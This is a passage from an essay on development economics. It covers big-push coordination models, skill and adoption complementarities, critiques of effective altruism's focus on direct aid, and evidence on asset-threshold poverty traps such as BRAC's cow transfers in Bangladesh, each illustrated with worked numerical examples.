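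The result changes if factories pay higher wages, as in the shoe example. Suppose a factory has to pay a wage of 1.2, a premium of 20 per cent, because people dislike factory work, and setting up takes 36 workers. A lone factory employs 86 people and pays them 103.2. It sells 100 units and loses 3.2. But its workers earn 17.2 more than they did before, so total income rises by 14. Almost all of that is spent on other sectors' products, so the factory enlarges the market for other firms even though it loses money.

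If every sector builds a factory, each has 64 productive workers, who make 128 units. Wages come to 120, so each factory earns 8. If only a share *n* of sectors build, and *y* units of each product are sold, a sector with a factory employs *y*/2 + 36 workers and a cottage sector employs *y*. Since there are 100 workers per sector, *y* = (100 − 36*n*)/(1 − *n*/2).

| Share of sectors with factories | Spending on each product | Profit of each factory |
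|---|---|---|
| One factory alone | 100 | −3.2 |
| 25% | 104 | −1.6 |
| 44% | 108 | 0 |
| 60% | 112 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 128 | 8 |

This is a coordination game with a threshold at about 44 per cent of sectors. A government that promoted one sector at a time would have to cover losses of up to 3.2 per factory until it reached the threshold. If all sectors built together, it would pay nothing. Murphy and colleagues similarly think that coordinated investment let South Korea industrialise at a lower cost in tariffs and subsidies than a piecemeal approach would have.

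The model gives two equilibria only within a narrow range. If a factory takes *F* workers to set up, a lone factory earns 40 − 1.2*F*, which is negative when *F* is above about 33. When all sectors build, each factory earns 80 − 2*F*, which is positive when *F* is below 40. Between 33 and 40, a push would work. Below that range, factories spread without a push, and above it, they lose money even when all sectors build.

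In the model, income per sector rises from 100 to 128, but 20 of the extra 28 only compensates workers for work they dislike. The remaining 8 is profit, so workers are better off only if they own shares. The higher wages would still appear as progress in a count of people below a poverty line.

Whether industry develops can also depend on how income is distributed. In *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) argue that the first demand for manufactured goods must come from farming or export income, and that this income must reach enough people to create a market for mass-produced goods, since a few rich families would spend it on luxuries.

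### Factories that pay off later

A push can also work without a wage premium if factories take time to pay off. Suppose that setting up a factory takes 60 of a sector's 100 workers this year, and that from next year each factory worker makes two units. A firm that builds alone will earn 50 next year, less than its cost of 60. If every sector builds, people will spend 200 on each product next year, and each factory will earn 100. The investment then pays as long as 100 next year is worth more than 60 today.

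Murphy and colleagues quote the historian John Sawyer's account of nineteenth-century America, where over-optimistic entrepreneurs kept investing against the evidence and may have created the growth that justified their investments. In Murphy and colleagues' model, the entrepreneurs need not be irrational, because each is right to invest if the others do.

Poor households may be unable to wait, however, because output this year would fall from 100 to 40. Suppose halving a person's income doubles the value they place on an extra dollar. Households that will consume five times as much next year then value a dollar next year at no more than 20 cents today. The factory's 100 next year is worth at most 20 today, so nobody builds. With these preferences, the model does not allow both outcomes at any setup cost. Foreign loans would soften the fall in consumption, which is one reason Rosenstein-Rodan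 wanted them.

Railways, power stations and ports also link firms, because each user helps pay for something they all need. Suppose the same factories cannot sell anything without a railway. Setting up takes 60 workers in half the sectors and 70 in the other half, and a dollar next year is worth the same as a dollar today. If every firm builds, the lower-cost factories can afford to pay the railway 40 each and the higher-cost ones 30. The railway's owner cannot tell them apart, so to keep them all as customers it can charge only 30. If the railway costs 33 per sector, private investors will not build it, although the factories would gain 35 on average.

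A subsidy of a little over 3 per sector would solve that problem. But investors might never build even a railway that cost only 25. A firm that builds a factory alone still earns 50 against a cost of 60, so each firm waits for the others, and the railway's investors wait for the firms. A government that builds the railway without the factories gets what Murphy and colleagues call a "white elephant".

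Hirschman's approach works better for railways than in the model with higher wages, where nearly half the sectors had to industrialize. One large industry can sometimes supply enough freight for a railway by itself, as Murphy and colleagues say coffee did in Colombia during the boom of the 1880s.

### Skills and seeds

Workers' skills can depend on one another in much the same way. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the components whose failure in the cold caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to explode. Kremer considers products that need several tasks, any of which can ruin the whole. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and the value of the product is proportional to all the workers' *q*s multiplied together. With ten tasks, a team whose workers all have a skill of 0.95 produces 60 per cent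 of the full value, three times as much as a team whose workers all have a skill of 0.85.

A firm with good workers in nine jobs will pay the most for a good worker in the tenth, so skilled people end up working together. Kremer shows that each person has the right incentive to study if employers can see exactly how skilled people are. Otherwise, a person's return from schooling depends on how many others have been to school.

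In a simple model, two workers make a product worth 200 multiplied by both their skill levels, and they split the earnings equally. Schooling costs 28 and raises a worker's skill from 0.5 to 0.9. With an unschooled partner, it raises a worker's earnings from 25 to 45, which is less than it costs. With a schooled partner, it raises them from 45 to 81, which is more than it costs. If partners meet at random, schooling is worthwhile only when more than half the population gets it, so there is one equilibrium in which everyone studies and another in which nobody does. If people could recognise skill, two friends could both go to school, work together and earn 81 each. A trustworthy examination might therefore do as much as a large education subsidy.

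Kremer thinks his theory helps explain why income per head in the United States was then twenty times that of Bangladesh. He cites a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills by the economic historian Gregory Clark, which found that one worker in New England did the work of 2.3 Germans or nearly six Indians, although mills everywhere used the same equipment. This fits the theory, but differences in management or discipline could produce the same figures, and Kremer accepts that each of his facts may have several causes.

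Farmers who learn from their neighbours face a similar problem, but a small payment may solve it. Suppose a new crop costs 15 to try and has a 40 per cent chance of suiting the local soil, in which case it earns the farmer an extra 30 over the following years. A trial returns only 12 on average, so nobody runs one. But twenty neighbours could copy a success without taking any risk, and they would gain 12 each on average. The trial would return an average of 252 to the village as a whole, and a payment of 4 would persuade one farmer to run it.

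If varying weather makes one harvest a poor guide, farmers may wait until they have seen several good ones. Bandiera and colleagues note that adoption can then have a tipping point. Even so, a few demonstration plots could be enough. If the crop didn't suit the soil, the village would lose little by finding out.

### Large effects from small obstacles

These models mostly assume that firms are alike, but the second equilibrium can disappear when firms differ, just as it can when farmers differ. In *Big Push in Distorted Economies*, Buera, Hopenhayn and colleagues (2024) built a model with many kinds of firm and fitted it to data on business sizes in the United States and India. Firms buy inputs from one another, so when some modernise, the others get cheaper inputs and larger markets. They also face stiffer competition, which has the opposite effect.

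The model includes obstacles that fall most heavily on productive firms, as some taxes and regulations do. Buera and colleagues started with the American economy and raised these obstacles to India's level. Consumption fell by 60 per cent, four times the effect in standard models without complementarity, yet the economy had only one equilibrium throughout. India was outside the range of conditions that produce two equilibria, but close enough that the researchers do not rule out two equilibria there.

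A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the yearly cost of using modern methods ranges evenly from 0 to 100 across 100 firms. Each firm that modernises gains 10, plus 0.75 for every firm that has modernised. The economy settles at 40 modernised firms, because each of them gains 40 and modernising would cost any other firm more than that.

Now suppose officials demand a bribe of 5 from every modern firm. If each firm's gain did not depend on other firms, five firms would give up. But each firm that gives up reduces the gain for the rest, so more follow, and the economy settles at 20 modern firms. Ending the bribes would double that number.

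The finding weakens the case for a temporary push, because an economy with only one equilibrium returns to it when the push ends. It strengthens the case for removing obstacles, since modest reforms can have large effects. The factor of four comes from a model, not an observed reform, and it depends on how strongly firms in real economies benefit from one another.

Differences in wealth can also create a second equilibrium, as Lagunoff and Ushchev (2026) show in *Inequality, Welfare, and the Cost of Coordination Failure*. In their model, the return on saving rises with the total that everyone saves. When people expect a low return, each extra dollar of wealth adds less to saving than the one before, so moving wealth from poor to rich reduces total saving. When people expect a high return, the same transfer increases it. Once inequality passes a certain level, the single equilibrium splits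 into a good one and a bad one, and the gap between them widens as inequality grows. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a push could work in one country and fail in another with the same average wealth.

### Exports and private deals

Exporters do not need customers at home, so free trade should remove the trap in the shoe example. Bandiera and colleagues agree that such traps are less likely in small open economies. Murphy and colleagues accept the objection in theory but cite figures on fast-growing countries between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. In those with more than 20 million people, home demand accounted for 72 to 74 per cent of growth in industrial output. Even in South Korea, known for its exports, the figure was 53 per cent between 1955 and 1973.

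These figures show that home sales mattered, but not that firms could not have sold more abroad. They are also about half a century old. This objection considerably weakens the version of the argument that depends on home demand, at least for small countries near good ports.

It is much weaker where firms depend on things they cannot import. Glăvan quotes the economist Dani Rodrik on a grower who wants to export orchids. The grower needs electricity, irrigation, transport and protection from the neighbours' pests, and nobody will supply these until there are enough greenhouses to pay for them. Suppose a cold store at the airport costs 100 a year to run and is worth 12 a year to each grower. It needs at least nine growers to cover its cost, whatever orchids sell for abroad. Skilled labour can pose the same problem, because people train for a trade only if local firms will employ them, and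 firms come only if they can find trained workers.

Glăvan, who defends free markets, doubts that such cases need a government. He says that every economy has coordination problems and that entrepreneurs make money by finding and solving them. If nobody has built an airport and hotels in some region, perhaps customers would rather spend their money on something else. The underground line supports his view, since a private company solved that problem by buying the land. Nine orchid growers could also sign a contract to share a cold store.

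Private deals become harder as the number of firms rises. In the model with higher wages, one company would have to control 44 per cent of the economy's sectors before its factories broke even. Glăvan also believes that profit and loss push a market economy towards its best equilibrium, but in that model the economy stays poor because any entrepreneur who built a factory alone would lose money. He is probably right about most problems on the scale of an airport, but wrong about a whole economy if it is in such a trap.

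### What planners know and want

In the factory model, a government would need to know details such as the wage premium and the setup cost to tell whether its economy is in a trap. With a wage premium of 20 per cent and a setup cost of 36 workers, a push succeeds. If the premium is 30 per cent instead, every factory loses 2 even after all sectors have built. If the premium is 20 per cent but the setup cost is only 30 workers, a lone factory earns 4, so firms would have built without help. In all three cases, the government would see a poor country with no factories beforehand.

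Glăvan adds that a government may never find out whether its push worked. If a subsidised industry survives, it might have grown without the subsidy, or it may have crowded out something better. Because a big push covers many industries at once, a mistake could damage the whole economy, whereas an ordinary subsidy would waste money on a few firms.

A government could limit both the knowledge it needs and the cost of a mistake by guaranteeing factories against losses for three years, much like the guarantee that might move the village of 100 farmers at no cost. If the setup cost is 42 instead of 36, each factory loses 4 a year, which is about 3 per cent of national income, until the guarantee ends. Glăvan objects that bailing out investors amounts to state control of their investments, since it removes the discipline of profit and loss. That discipline would return after three years, provided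 the government let the guarantee lapse.

Whether it would do so depends on motives. Firms that depend on support have a strong incentive to lobby for more, and officials can profit from granting it. *Poverty Traps and the Robust Political Economy of Development Assistance* argues that models of poverty traps lead to sound policies only if reformers are well-meaning and well-informed, and that the case for a big push fails without those assumptions. The economist William Easterly, whom Glăvan quotes, thinks that an unfree country with a benevolent ruler may get rich, but that many other unfree countries will stay very poor. In his view, democracy and free markets improve the average result and make disasters less likely.

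These doubts count more against plans in which officials choose the industries than against roads, power and ports. Murphy and colleagues argue that such projects are fairly standard, so a government can build them without the local knowledge that makes private entrepreneurs better at running a shoe factory. But the government still has to build them honestly, and Glăvan thinks that the most important poverty traps come from governments themselves, through war and self-reinforcing corruption. Where officials take a bribe from every firm that modernises, the same officials would probably run the push.

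## The case for changing institutions first

If the officials who would run a big push also take bribes from every firm that modernises, it seems sensible to deal with the officials first. Many critics of aid apply the same reasoning to poverty in general. They argue that people stay poor because of laws, trade terms and the distribution of power, so help that leaves these unchanged will always be needed.

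The critics differ about why institutions matter. Some philosophers think rich people benefit from unjust rules and so owe the poor reform as well as gifts. Several economists stress that some people in poor countries benefit from bad rules and will defend them. Others care mainly about economic growth, which they think has reduced poverty far more than aid has. These views can conflict in practice. Someone who agrees with the philosophers might campaign against the market economy, while many advocates of growth want to expand it.

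### Treating the symptoms

In *Doing Good Better* (2015), the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, advises readers to compare charities by how much health one more pound would buy, and to ask what would happen without their help. In her review of the book, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, Srinivasan objects that he does not discuss the sources of the misery he wants to relieve, which she says include debt, war, corruption and the terms of international trade. She adds that he works out what one person should do by assuming that everybody else will carry on as usual.

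When the farmers of Palanpur sow late, each takes the others' behaviour as fixed. Anyone who always reasons this way will overlook the way out of a coordination trap. Srinivasan is right about this, but effective altruists can avoid the mistake. A charity can use MacAskill's method to ask what recruiting 51 farmers, rather than one, would achieve.

In *Can “Effective Altruism” Really Change The World?*, Herzog (2016) argues that most existing institutions serve small elites and keep large numbers of people poor. Habit and powerful interests make these institutions hard to change, but people created them and can remake them if they act together.

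Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, calls this kind of objection the palliative critique and finds versions of it in Mary Wollstonecraft, Kant and Marx. Malaria is one of his examples. Some countries with a climate suited to the disease have no epidemic because their public health systems work. The World Health Organization certified Paraguay as malaria-free in 2018 and credited government policy. Charities that hand out nets don't fix a weak health system, and Lechterman thinks they may weaken it further, because the government is under less pressure to raise taxes and pay for clinics, charities hire away government staff, and citizens have less reason to hold officials to account.

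These effects are plausible, but their size matters. Suppose a government would have bought 30 of every 100 nets that foreign donors supply. The donors then add 70 nets, and the government has money left for something else. The gifts would do harm overall only if they delayed a working health system that would have saved more lives than the nets. Lechterman points out that in 2016 GiveWell admitted to having "little sense of how important a concern this is" for its top-rated net charity. The criticism is fair, but he offers no estimate either.

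Some harmful rules are international, such as farm subsidies in rich countries and the conventions that let dictators sell their countries' oil. Lechterman cites the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who estimates that such rules cost the world's poor nearly $1 trillion a year. Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, uses lower estimates of about $100 billion a year for trade barriers and $25 billion for illicit financial flows. Pogge's total is eight times as large, partly because he counts more rules, but even the lower total is about twice the $64 billion that private donors in rich countries gave to poor countries in 2014. Neither total measures how much of the loss a campaign could prevent.

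Lechterman also argues that aid can wrong the people it helps. A slave whose owner never interferes is still not free, because the owner could interfere at any time. A village that relies on foreign donors for its medicine is unfree in a milder way, because it depends on their goodwill, and they may give elsewhere when GiveWell revises its list. If the donors' wealth comes partly from colonial rule or unfair trade, their money is also closer to a debt than a gift, so they have no right to decide how the poor should use it.

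Lechterman supports this with *Voices of the Poor*, a survey of 60,000 people in 50 countries. People in severe need complained more of powerlessness, shame and humiliation than of pain or discomfort. Lechterman infers that many would accept a shorter and less comfortable life to escape some forms of domination. That conclusion is stronger than the survey supports, because people who complain most about humiliation may still want bed nets. Donors could test this by offering them a choice between nets and money, although Lechterman thinks that even cash treats a community as inferior if foreigners distribute it outside democratic channels.

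The philosopher Timothy Syme puts the objection in socialist terms. In *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, he says that effective altruists neglect evidence about how whole systems work, and so can end up supporting the system that causes the poverty. He argues that charity as it exists depends on a norm that what people do with their property is nobody else's business, and he suspects that each donation strengthens the norm. A commenter replied that $1 million for malaria nets saves about 200 lives, and doubted that the donation's effect on norms could do enough harm to outweigh that. Syme answered that this depends on how likely socialism is to come about and work, and on how many lives it would save.

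On Syme's numbers, if socialism would save 100 million lives, a $1 million donation does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance of socialism by more than one in 500,000. At that rate, the $64 billion that private donors gave in 2014 would have lowered the chance by about 13 percentage points in a single year, which is hard to believe. Syme accepts that his claim about norms is conjecture, but his broader point, that any defence of charity relies on some view of how economies develop, does not depend on it.

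### Does the movement already agree?

*The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (Berkey, 2017) replies that nothing in effective altruism rules out institutional reform. Effective altruists want to do whatever the evidence suggests will do the most good, so if reform does more good than bed nets, they should work on reform. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, had already made the same argument from inside the movement. Srinivasan concedes the point in principle and notes that some effective altruists already campaign on immigration and factory farming.

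Berkey insists, however, that the chance of success must count. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who observes that nobody blames a battlefield doctor for treating the wounded instead of removing the causes of war. The analogy suits people with special skills better than it suits donors, because a surgeon would probably make a poor diplomat, whereas a donor can fund either medical care or diplomacy.

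In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Berkey says that if millions of people were working together to reform global institutions, one more person would be much more likely to do good by joining them. Since they are not, direct help may be the better choice. But this describes a coordination game among donors. Suppose each of 100 donors can either buy nets that do 10 units of good or support a campaign that does 3,000 units in total if at least 60 donors back it and nothing otherwise. If they all buy nets, they do 1,000 units of good, and a donor who switched alone would waste the money. If 60 back the campaign and 40 buy nets, they do 3,400 units, and no donor can do better by switching. Berkey's advice is correct for a lone donor when everyone else is buying nets, but it also helps keep them all buying nets.

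The problem is easy to solve in this example because the donors all want the same thing. They could sign pledges that take effect only when 60 people have signed. Real campaigns seldom have a known threshold, but a fund that collects money from many donors can coordinate their giving in much the same way.

Berkey also notes that reform takes so long that it would mostly help people other than today's poor. Respect for people who are poor now therefore cannot require reform, since they would go without help in the meantime. Lechterman thinks this should not trouble effective altruists, who value future lives as much as present ones. He assumes that good institutions tend to maintain themselves, so a successful reform could keep billions of people from being poor. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, since a reform that a later government reverses would have much smaller benefits.

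The critics' main answer to Berkey is that the movement's methods bias it against reform, even if its principles allow reform. Researchers can randomly assign nets or cash to villages, but they can't randomly assign citizens to health systems or trade rules, so anyone who insists on the best evidence will tend to choose small programmes. Gabriel found that all but one of the charities that GiveWell and a similar organisation recommended worked on neglected tropical diseases, a field with plenty of trials. Effective altruists also try to change causes as the evidence changes. Gabriel contrasts this with the campaigners against slavery, who stayed with one cause when the odds looked poor, and so were ready when opportunities came. Broi adds in his *Summary of my academic paper “Effective Altruism and Systemic Change”* that the movement's usual method assumes diminishing returns, an assumption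 that fits systemic change poorly.

The movement's estimates of political work also seem to favour conventional politics. Srinivasan describes how MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to run for Parliament by estimating her odds of becoming an MP at one in thirty and the expected value of trying at £8 million. Nobody could do the same calculation for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, she writes, because it would require assigning a value and a probability to an unrecognisably different world. She is probably right, but that difficulty is a reason to doubt anyone confident that the revolution would be worth it.

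Lechterman thinks effective altruists would bring this bias to politics. Oxfam persuaded the government of Ghana to spend some of its oil revenue on small farmers, and the philosopher Peter Singer estimated the return on the campaign at 580 per cent in one year. Lechterman attributes the campaign's success to the reputation and local partnerships Oxfam had built over decades, work that donors would not have funded if they had demanded a measurable return from each campaign. He also cites the political scientist Steven Teles, who believes American conservatives gained ground from the 1970s partly because their donors funded organisations and accepted losses, while liberal donors wanted measurable results.

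The philosopher Alice Crary goes further in Radical Philosophy's *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, arguing that the movement cannot correct this bias because it tries to judge actions from a neutral standpoint outside the world. She thinks people can recognise injustice only from within a society, using sensitivities that a neutral observer gives up, so it makes no sense to rank all actions by how much good they do. Even if she is right, a donor with a limited budget still has to choose between a clinic and a campaign. If political change is as unpredictable as Crary says, its effects are hard to measure, but it is equally hard to know that a campaign will help.

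There may also be an opposite bias, towards systemic change. *Systemic change becomes non-systemic change and vice versa*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, leans towards systemic change but reports a suggestion from the writer's friend that most people, if surveyed, would say it is better to treat the causes of poverty than the symptoms. If so, direct help might be short of money. However, the survey is hypothetical, and people's donations may not match their answers.

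### Rules that somebody profits from

Nobody profits from late sowing in Palanpur, but many bad rules benefit someone. Lechterman contrasts a deworming programme, which benefits almost everyone involved, with public health reforms through which drug companies, local elites and foreign aid workers may lose money or influence.

A single opponent can reverse the switch in the village of 100 farmers, where the new method pays better once more than half use it. Suppose a moneylender earns 500 a season while the farmers use the old method, and nothing once they have all switched and earn 70 each. A charity recruits 51 farmers, who earn 40.6 each, and the others are about to follow. The moneylender pays two of the 51 farmers 1 each to go back to the old method that season. With 49 users left, the new method pays 39.4, less than the old method's 40, so the whole village returns to the old method.

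If the moneylender waits until everyone has switched, he has to pay 51 farmers a little over 30 each, or about 1,550 in all, which he would recover from a little over three seasons of renewed lending. If he succeeds, the farmers lose 3,000 a season, six times what he gains. Together they could easily outbid him, but each would rather let the others pay. A reformer in this village therefore needs to recruit well over 51 farmers and leave behind an organisation that can respond to the moneylender.

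Samuel Bowles, who talked to the sharecropper in Palanpur, has studied unequal customs, such as the shares that landowners and tenants take of a crop. In his models, an unequal custom can last for a very long time even if a more equal one would produce more, and it tends to last longer where the poor greatly outnumber the rich. Suppose a custom collapses if more than half the tenants refuse it in the same season, and each tenant has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. With 10 tenants, the custom would collapse about once in 21 seasons, and with 100 tenants, roughly once in 100,000. This calculation assumes that tenants decide independently, whereas a tenants' union is meant to help them refuse together.

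Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), which Lechterman cites, explain why rulers may block reforms that would enrich their countries. New industries enrich people who may then threaten the ruler's power. Suppose a ruler takes 30 per cent of a national income of 100. A reform would double the national income but leave him only a 40 per cent chance of staying in office. His expected income would fall from 30 to 24, so he blocks the reform. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the emperors of nineteenth-century Austria and Russia, who held back railways for fear of unrest. The country could offer the ruler a pension that would leave everyone better off, but he has little reason to trust the offer, because once he has lost power he cannot make his successors pay.

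For a reformer, this differs from a coordination trap in two ways. Better information or a credible announcement will not persuade the ruler, who already understands the situation. Opponents of the reform may also spend money, which is why Alexander, in *Beware Systemic Change*, prefers causes without opponents.

Rulers do sometimes reform, however. Lechterman's main example of what institutions can achieve is China, where changes to property rights and the administration of farming began a four-decade decline in which about 800 million people have escaped poverty. Industry and exports also contributed. The Communist Party kept its power throughout and shared in the new wealth, which suggests that reforms are easier to pass when the people in power expect to gain from them. The example is good evidence that changes in rules can do more than any charity, but it does not show that outsiders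 can bring them about, since the Chinese government carried out the reforms.

### Growth instead of charity

The political scientists Yuen Yuen Ang and Ken Opalo and the economist Lant Pritchett all say that no economy has ever escaped poverty through foreign aid, or through gifts such as chickens and cash. Pritchett separates two questions that donors tend to confuse: how the people of a country such as Niger could become broadly prosperous, and how an agency with a modest budget can best relieve the worst effects of poverty there. Trials of cash, nets and livestock answer the second question, but he thinks they contribute little to answering the first.

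Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead brought this argument to effective altruists in their 2020 essay *Growth and the case against randomista development*. "Randomistas" are economists who rely on randomised trials. Hillebrandt and Halstead argue that research on growth, and advocacy for policies that promote it, probably do more good than the programmes that such trials support.

In a country of 50 million people with an average income of $1,000 a year, a reform that adds one percentage point to growth for ten years is worth about $27.5 billion over the decade. A donor with $10 million could fund either a campaign for the reform or cash transfers to people on a third of the average income. If a dollar is worth three times as much to them as to the average person, the transfers do as much good as $30 million of growth that goes to people on average incomes. The campaign does more good than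 the transfers if it raises the chance of reform by more than about one in 900.

That seems easy to achieve, but nobody can tell in advance whether a campaign raises the chance by one in 100 or one in 100,000. The economists may also choose the wrong reform. Lechterman recalls the popular resistance in Latin America to the International Monetary Fund's adjustment programmes, which economists had designed to promote growth. These problems justify a wide margin of error but don't refute the argument.

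Ang's question is less telling than it looks, because donors have never tried to end a country's poverty with transfers on an adequate scale. The lack of successful examples is therefore weak evidence about whether such transfers could work. The $64 billion that private donors gave in 2014 would come to about 22 cents a day for each of the 811 million people who are now extremely poor, and most of it did not go to them. Most charities also do not promise development, so a bed net that prevents a child's death has served its purpose even if the country's income stays the same.

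Development involves more than growth. Rwanda and Sierra Leone have similar incomes per head, but child mortality is about three times as high in Sierra Leone. This suggests that a government can greatly improve its people's health before the country is rich, and that outsiders might help it do so. In Zambia, the research firm IDinsight spent $70,000 on a trial of "Mama Kits", small packages for women who give birth in a clinic. Births in clinics rose by 47 per cent, and the government then expanded the scheme with its own money. The trial was a small, measurable project that changed what a state does for its citizens, so it is hard to place on either side of Pritchett's distinction.

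### With little money or little time

None of these critics gives ordinary people a good reason to stop donating. Herzog says explicitly that they should not stop, and she also asks them to question what their employers do and to join others in changing it. Halfway through reading the book she criticised, Srinivasan set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Uganda and Kenya.

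Berkey finds it puzzling that someone would vote for much higher taxes to help the poor, yet refuse to give the same money voluntarily. One possible answer is that such a voter knows everyone else will pay the tax too, and may be unwilling to give alone. But this would excuse the voter from giving only if a single gift achieved nothing by itself, which is not true of a bed net. Berkey thinks that giving and political action may both be duties.

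For people in rich countries who have more time than money, the rules of their own governments are a natural target. They have a vote on farm subsidies and drug patents, and nobody can accuse them of overruling foreign voters. Lechterman worries about wealthy donors who pay for campaigns in countries where they do not live and drown out people who have to live with the result. He would rather see donors help poor people speak for themselves. The farmers need similar help against the moneylender. He warns, though, that foreign money can damage a movement's reputation and that local elites may capture it. He has fewer doubts about donors paying to counter tobacco companies' marketing in poor countries, because they would be offsetting another outside influence.

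Few people can act directly on the argument about growth. A donor with $500 a year cannot finance an economic reform, and has no way to judge which think tank might bring one about. A pooled fund with expert staff could make that judgement better, and somebody choosing a career could become one of the experts. Bed nets and cash transfers remain a good choice for a donor who has no such fund to join and no time to campaign.

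## Are poor households trapped below an asset threshold?

Unlike bed nets, gifts of cash or livestock may have a lasting effect that depends on how much each household receives. If a family has a wealth of 100 and needs 250 to keep a cow, a single gift of 160 lets it escape poverty for good. Ten yearly gifts of 16 cost the same, but they raise its wealth only to about 171, and it falls back to 100 once they stop. Sharing the 160 among ten such families would have no lasting effect on any of them. If there is no threshold, gifts of every size fade at the same rate, so the donor loses nothing by making many small ones.

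### Why thresholds may be rare

Kraay and McKenzie concluded in 2014 that poverty traps are rare and occur mostly in remote or otherwise disadvantaged places. Their main reason for doubting household traps is that a threshold requires a gap in the range of investments open to a family. Suppose the family could also keep goats, which need a wealth of only 80 and add 60 a year. It would buy goats, its wealth would climb towards 300, and in the seventh year it could afford a cow. Most economies offer many such steps. In a survey of 2,200 small urban businesses in Sri Lanka, a tenth of the owners had started with $100 or less and almost a quarter with $500 or less.

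Small investments often earn high returns, which is evidence against a trap, because investments below a threshold should earn very little. Small grants to business owners earned an average of about 5 per cent a month in Sri Lanka and at least 20 per cent in Mexico. But returns were close to zero for women in Sri Lanka and for women with very small businesses in Ghana. The programmes that give cows mostly serve women who are poorer still and have no business, so this evidence is weakest for the people most likely to be trapped.

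The clearest example of an asset threshold comes from a study, described by Bandiera and colleagues, that followed 55 herding families in rural Ethiopia for 17 years. The families could invest only in cattle, with no alternatives such as goats or shops. A family with fewer than about 15 to 20 cattle could not make the seasonal journey to better pasture, so it had to stay on worn-out land near its camp, where its herd shrank. Larger herds tended to grow. The sample is small, but the explanation fits the herders' circumstances well.

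In *Poverty traps, convergence, and the dynamics of household income*, Arunachalam and Shenoy (2017) looked for thresholds among about 7,500 rural households in India over thirty years. They tested whether the chance of a loss drops at some level of wealth, which they did not need to know in advance. If every family tends towards a wealth of 100, a family at 130 has probably had a good year and will probably fall back, while a family at 70 will probably gain, so the chance of a loss rises steadily with wealth. But if there is a threshold at 250, a family at 240 will probably sink and one at 260 will probably rise, so the chance of a loss drops suddenly at that point.

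They found no asset threshold that trapped poor households, either in the 1970s, when India's economy stagnated, or between 1982 and 1999, when it grew. More than 60 per cent of the households in the poorest quarter in 1969 had moved to a higher quarter by 1982. That is a lot, since a completely random reshuffle would have moved 75 per cent. But some of these families were probably in the poorest quarter only because they had a bad year.

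Even without a trap, upper-caste households were converging to three times the wealth of disadvantaged-caste households. A poor family from a disadvantaged caste could expect to recover from bad luck, but only to a low level of wealth. If caste itself sets that level, the gains from a large gift would fade, and the family would need better access to land, jobs or schools. The test's main limitation is that it works best when families share roughly the same threshold. If thresholds vary widely, the sudden drop becomes a gentle bend that is easy to miss.

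### Cows in Bangladesh

The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from a graduation programme run by BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation. The programme gives very poor women a productive asset, training, and help with living costs for the first 40 weeks. Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, studied 6,732 of these women in more than 1,300 villages. The researchers randomly chose 20 of 40 areas to start in 2007, and the rest waited at least four years. About nine in ten women chose a cow, worth around 9,000 taka, or $490 at purchasing power parity.

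Asset thresholds are hard to find because households don't stay near them. In these villages, households clustered around two levels of productive assets, about 280 and 650,000 taka, with hardly anyone in between. Receiving cows moved more than 3,000 women into this gap, so researchers could see whether the women then gained or lost assets.

Balboni and colleagues plotted each woman's assets in 2011 against her assets just after the transfer. The curve had the S shape of a poverty trap and crossed the diagonal, where assets are unchanged, from below at 9,309 taka ($504). Over four years, women who started above this threshold increased their assets by 16 per cent on average, while women who started below it lost 14 per cent.

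The threshold was about 300 taka above the price of a typical cow, roughly what a cart or a shed cost. A woman who had a cart could take milk to distant markets and earn enough to feed the cow well. A woman without one could not borrow the money to buy a cart or rent one by the day. This explanation is plausible, but 300 taka was only about three weeks' earnings for these women, so it is surprising that so few found the money in four years.

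Eleven years after the transfer, the gap in productive assets between the women who had started above the threshold and those who had started below it was about 10,000 taka ($542) wider than at the start, and the women who had started above it were spending more. In the first years they had spent less, apparently because they were putting money into their businesses, so early spending alone would have suggested that the women below the threshold were doing better.

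Balboni and colleagues estimate that one-time payments totalling about $1 million would bring all the women whose choices they could model to the threshold. Together, these women would gain about $16 million a year if they eventually owned as much as their middle-class neighbours. This comparison favours the programme, because a woman who reaches the threshold may never become as rich as her neighbours.

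The experiment randomised who received a cow, but not how much each woman already owned. The S-shaped curve compares women who all received cows, so other differences between them, or between the places they lived, could explain why some prospered.

### Zeros and cow prices

In *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, the economists Dean Karlan, Amol Singh Raswan and Christopher Udry looked for the same pattern in seven similar programmes, in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and another part of Bangladesh. The curve did not convincingly cross the diagonal from below in any of them, and the chance of gaining assets did not jump at any level of wealth. They point out that the samples may have been too small to reveal a threshold, or the gifts too small to bring families near one. Still, if thresholds just above the price of a cow were common, at least one of the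 seven programmes should probably have shown signs of one.

They then returned to the original data and raised two objections, one of which concerns logarithms. Averages in taka give a lot of weight to a few households that become much richer, so Balboni and colleagues averaged logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. A household that doubles its assets then cancels out one that loses half. But zero has no logarithm, and 8.4 per cent of households reported no assets four years after the transfer. Balboni and colleagues therefore used a formula that in effect adds 1,000 taka to every household's assets, and the choice of 1,000 affects the result.

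Suppose ten women each start with 10,000 taka. Four years later, nine of them have 12,000 and one has nothing.

| Method | Average change |
|---|---|
| Plain average in taka | +8% |
| Logarithms after adding 10,000 taka | +2% |
| Logarithms after adding 1,000 taka | −9% |
| Logarithms after adding 1 taka | −53% |

Each row covers the same women and changes only the sum added to their assets before taking logarithms. A smaller sum lowers the poorest woman's logarithm the most, so her loss outweighs the others' gains by more. Women just below the supposed threshold were more likely to end up with nothing, so a smaller sum lowers the left side of the curve most.

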